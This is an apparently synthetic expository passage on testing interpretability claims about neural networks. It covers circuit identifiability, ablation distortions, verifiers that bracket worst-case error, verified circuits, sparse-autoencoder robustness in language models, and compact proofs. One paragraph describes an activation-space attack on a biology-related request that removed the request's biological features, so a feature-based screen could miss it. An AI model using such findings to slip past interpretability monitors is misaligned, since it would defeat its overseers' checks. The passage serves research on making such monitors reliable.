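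Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how often this kind of ambiguity arises. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried every way of removing neurons and connections. They found 85 smaller circuits that still gave only correct answers. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways.

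They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could play the role of each intermediate step. To count as a perfect match, the neurons had to respond as the algorithm predicted when the researchers changed their values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Adding internal quantities to a test therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

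As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so a network that has to compute more with the same number of neurons may be less ambiguous.

Some of this ambiguity probably arises because Méloux and colleagues tested their circuits on a small domain, inputs of 0 and 1 with a little noise. Two circuits that give the same outputs there could differ on an input such as (0.5, 3). A search over a wider domain would expose that difference, but no search can separate circuits that give the same outputs everywhere.

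Researchers who read a claim from the weights have less freedom, because the weights determine every intermediate value. They can still describe the same calculation in different ways. Consider a bilinear layer whose output is x₁² + x₂². One researcher describes it as two detectors, one for each pixel. Another describes it as a detector for the sum of the pixels and one for their difference, because

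*x₁² + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/2*

Surviving a search supports the claim that the output is x₁² + x₂², but not the claim that the layer has a separate detector for each pixel. The eigenvectors don't determine which pair of patterns the layer detects, because the two eigenvalues are equal and either pair is a valid choice. No input can refute the formula for one pair without also refuting the formula for the other.

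A score that includes internal quantities can distinguish between the two descriptions. On the input (1, 1), the first description predicts intermediate values of 1 and 1, and the second predicts 2 and 0. If the layer has one unit that computes x₁² and another that computes x₂², the second description is wrong about the units even though its formula for the output is correct.

Tests that intervene on internal values can also mislead, because the intervention itself may distort the result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the usual score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well above the other. Some of these disagreements could be harmless, since the score compares full probability distributions rather than counting matching answers.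 But the researchers also found evidence that the score is distorted by resample ablation, which gives the parts inside the circuit inputs they wouldn't receive in a normal run. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings. This supports their explanation, but it isn't a general success rate because the researchers had selected those 100 cases.

Those circuits came from data, and the percentages don't carry over to weight-derived claims. But the distortion could affect any test that replaces internal values. Comparing the claimed values with those in an unmodified run avoids this distortion, although a match wouldn't show that the network uses those values to produce its output.

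Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict or control a model. Both descriptions of the bilinear layer predict its output equally well, but they imply different results when someone edits the layer. Deleting the unit that computes x₁² leaves x₂², which matches the first description. Someone relying on the second would expect half the squared sum or half the squared difference to remain.

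## Combining search with formal verification

A *verifier* is a program that works from the opposite side to a search, by proving that no input in the domain has a violation score above some number. Let M be the highest violation score anywhere in the domain. If an attack finds an input that scores 0.3, M is at least 0.3. If a verifier proves that no input scores above 0.8, M is at most 0.8. Together they bracket the worst error:

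*best score an attack found ≤ M ≤ bound a verifier proved*

Suppose the attack finds an input where the claim is off by 0.3, and the verifier proves that the error never exceeds 0.8. These results refute the claim at a tolerance of 0.2 and certify it at a tolerance of 1, but leave it undecided at 0.5 because the largest error could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The attack may be too weak, the proof too pessimistic, or both. For a single bilinear layer and inputs of a fixed length, the largest error can be computed exactly from the largest dropped eigenvalue, but most networks have no such formula.

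### How a verifier bounds the error

Most verifiers use *bound propagation*. They start with the range of values each input can take and compute, layer by layer, the range each later value can take.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the simplified model is x/2, so the mismatch is ReLU(x) − x/2. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so the mismatch lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This bound is valid but loose, because a mismatch of 1.5 would need x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

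*Branching* tightens the bound by splitting the domain. When x is between −1 and 0, the neuron is off and the mismatch is −x/2. When x is between 0 and 1, the neuron is on and the mismatch is x − x/2 = x/2. Both are at most 0.5, so the upper bound falls from 1.5 to 0.5. An attack that tries x = 1 finds a mismatch of 0.5, which equals the upper bound.

Better verifiers propagate linear bounds instead of ranges. On this domain ReLU(x) is at most x/2 + 0.5, so ReLU(x) - x/2 is at most 0.5, and the verifier can show this without splitting the domain. In a larger network, these bounds are slightly loose at each neuron and the looseness accumulates, so the verifier still has to split the problem into cases. Each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion.

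The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, won the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Several entrants first search for an input that violates the property and try to prove the property only if they find none, which saves time whenever the search succeeds.

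### Circuits that hold over a whole neighborhood

A verifier normally examines one network, but a circuit claim compares two, so Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. In the circuit, they set everything outside it to zero. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs over a neighborhood of a test image, meaning every image whose pixels each differ from the test image's by at most ε.

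To choose a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the whole network and tried removing one part at a time. In the sampling version, they accepted a removal if the output stayed within the tolerance on a batch of three test images. In the verified version, they accepted it only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within the tolerance across the whole neighborhood of each image. They then checked every finished circuit with the verifier. They used small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

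| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, verified | Mean time, sampled | Mean time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All of the verified circuits passed, but this was guaranteed because the same test selected and graded them. The more informative result is that the guarantee required only about one to three extra parts per circuit. The sampling baseline is weak, since it uses three images and never searches near them. A gradient search within the neighborhood of each image might have found much better circuits with a small fraction of the verifier's compute, but Hadad and colleagues don't report that comparison.

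On CIFAR-10, the verified method took 50 minutes per circuit, about 13,000 times as long as sampling, even though the network had only 72 removable parts. Each query had a 45-second limit, and the procedure kept any part whose removal the verifier couldn't certify in that time, so some of the circuits may be larger than necessary.

The results depend on the size of the neighborhood. On MNIST, when ε was raised from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29, most of the network. A claim that a small circuit is sufficient may be true only on a very small domain.

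Hadad and colleagues also kept the input fixed and certified circuits against all the values that the removed parts could take on nearby inputs. This is the provable counterpart of an adversarial ablation. Circuits chosen by setting the removed parts to zero held in only 38 to 58% of cases. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the ones chosen by zeroing (17 neurons against 20), presumably because zero can be further from a neuron's normal value than any value it takes on nearby inputs.

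Removing parts one at a time can stop too early, because two parts that cancel each other out can only be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the certificate covers inputs and replacement values together, the replacement values come from a domain that includes all those inputs, and any mixture of permitted values is also permitted. Under these conditions, adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, so the procedure ends with a circuit that would become invalid if any group of parts were removed. The mixture condition is demanding, because a real network may never produce some of the mixtures.

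These circuits come from tests around particular images, so they aren't claims read from the weights. But the method only needs two functions that take the same input, so a simplified model read from the weights could replace the circuit.

### Replacement networks in language models

Ladner and Althoff use the same two-sided approach on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open language models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each sentence, they collect paraphrases and record the model's activations at one chosen word. They take the smallest box that contains these activations, with a separate range for each coordinate. This box is the domain for both the attack and the verifier.

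They first attacked the features, comparing the 20 strongest before and after the attack. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap averaged 0.27 when the paraphrases changed one word to a synonym. It averaged 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20, when another language model had rephrased the whole sentence. GPT-2's transcoder had the highest overlap, with 0.70 for synonyms and 0.38 for rephrased sentences.

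The main example is a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample". One permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". A search of the resulting box removed all four biological features from the top eight, so a person who relied on those features to screen requests might have let this one through. But the search optimized activations rather than words, so the example doesn't show that any actual rewording would hide the features.

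They then bracketed the replacement's largest error in any coordinate. These are the median bounds for the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B:

| Paraphrases that define the box | Error is at least (attack) | Error is at most (verifier) |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The upper bound is about four times the lower bound in the first row and ten times in the last. This autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and in a larger box the verifier can't determine which 32 those are. About 5,300 features are undecided with one synonym, and nearly all are undecided with a full rephrasing.

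In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers. The attacks found larger errors there too, so a loose proof can't be the whole explanation.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, using a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors. This cut the verified upper bound by roughly 90%, though the median bound was still about 50, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Retraining is a fair way to repair a claim because it changes only the explanation, not the language model. It raised the median upper bound from 11 to 30 on the smallest domain they tried, where each coordinate could move by only 0.01, but lowered it from 320 to 95 when the limit was 0.1.

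A smaller error did little to keep the features stable. The verifier counts a feature as safe if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value in the box. Only two or three of the top 20 features passed, but this is a lower bound, so more may stay in the top 20 in practice.

Ladner and Althoff think the language model is probably responsible, because its next-token prediction changes on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model computes something different, a faithful replacement should show different features. This caveat is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the cause. The top prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, although the activations behind it may still have shifted, and some of the missing features may be stable ones that the verifier couldn't certify.

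The autoencoders and transcoders learned their features from data, so these numbers don't carry over to claims derived from weights. Bracketing works for any replacement function, so it can be used for those claims too.

### Proofs that use the explanation

The verifiers above don't use a researcher's understanding of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses that understanding to construct proofs that a network answers correctly on at least a certain percentage of all possible inputs.

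Such a proof sets the parts that the explanation leaves out to their worst possible values. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 3 points ahead of the next-highest one. If the rest of the network can reduce that lead by at most 2, the answer is guaranteed to be right. If the rest could reduce it by 4, the proof has to count the input as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

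Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They could check all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs to compare the guaranteed accuracy with the true accuracy.

| What the proof uses | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
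|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also the pattern in the attention weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

An explanation shortens a proof by showing which inputs can share a check. For instance, position has almost no effect on these networks, so the proof can assume the worst ordering of the four numbers instead of testing every ordering. A more accurate explanation makes the guarantee tighter because it leaves less of the network's behavior unexplained. The explanation here treats the attention weights as a single pattern, and networks that fit this description more closely tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length.

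The main obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. The attention weights are a product of four matrices, and simplifying the product as a whole introduces only a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to guarantee anything useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

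Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They turned two explanations of these networks into proofs. Each proof builds an idealized network that follows the explanation, calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. It then counts the inputs on which that lead is too large for the difference to change the answer.

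An earlier explanation, based on neurons that respond the same way to whole groups of rearrangements, guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network. The new explanation by Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Computing this guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for running every input, because the idealized network is so symmetrical that one run establishes its lead on all 14,400 inputs.

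The new explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding. They still don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever writes the proof may have assumed worse values than necessary. A tight guarantee, by contrast, is strong evidence that the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy.

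These two studies come closest to testing weight-derived claims. They also cover every input the networks can receive, which is possible because the inputs are short lists of symbols.

### What a certificate leaves open

In other cases, a certificate covers only the domain someone chose, often because a larger one was too hard to certify. The CIFAR-10 certificates cover only tiny changes to a few photographs, so they exclude a speckled image that resembles none of them. This raises the same dispute as before about whether the exclusion is fair. The certificates for language models cover a box of activations at one layer. They would cover text passing through the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's certified box. Ladner and Althoff report that their box at layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small for this.

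A certificate doesn't establish that a feature's label is correct, because a verifier needs the claim as a formula and nobody has a formula for "contains a curve". A second network could replace the human judge, but the certificate would then depend on that network's judgments, including its mistakes. Proving that features are stable doesn't help, because a replacement model whose features are always on would be perfectly stable but wouldn't explain anything about the original model.

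Scale is the most obvious limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tests changed only one pixel. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Even on small image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

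The verifier can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One of its benchmarks contains planted counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss, so any tool that reports a proof on those cases must have a bug. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and real networks don't use it. A bound well below the tolerance is therefore safer than one that barely meets it.
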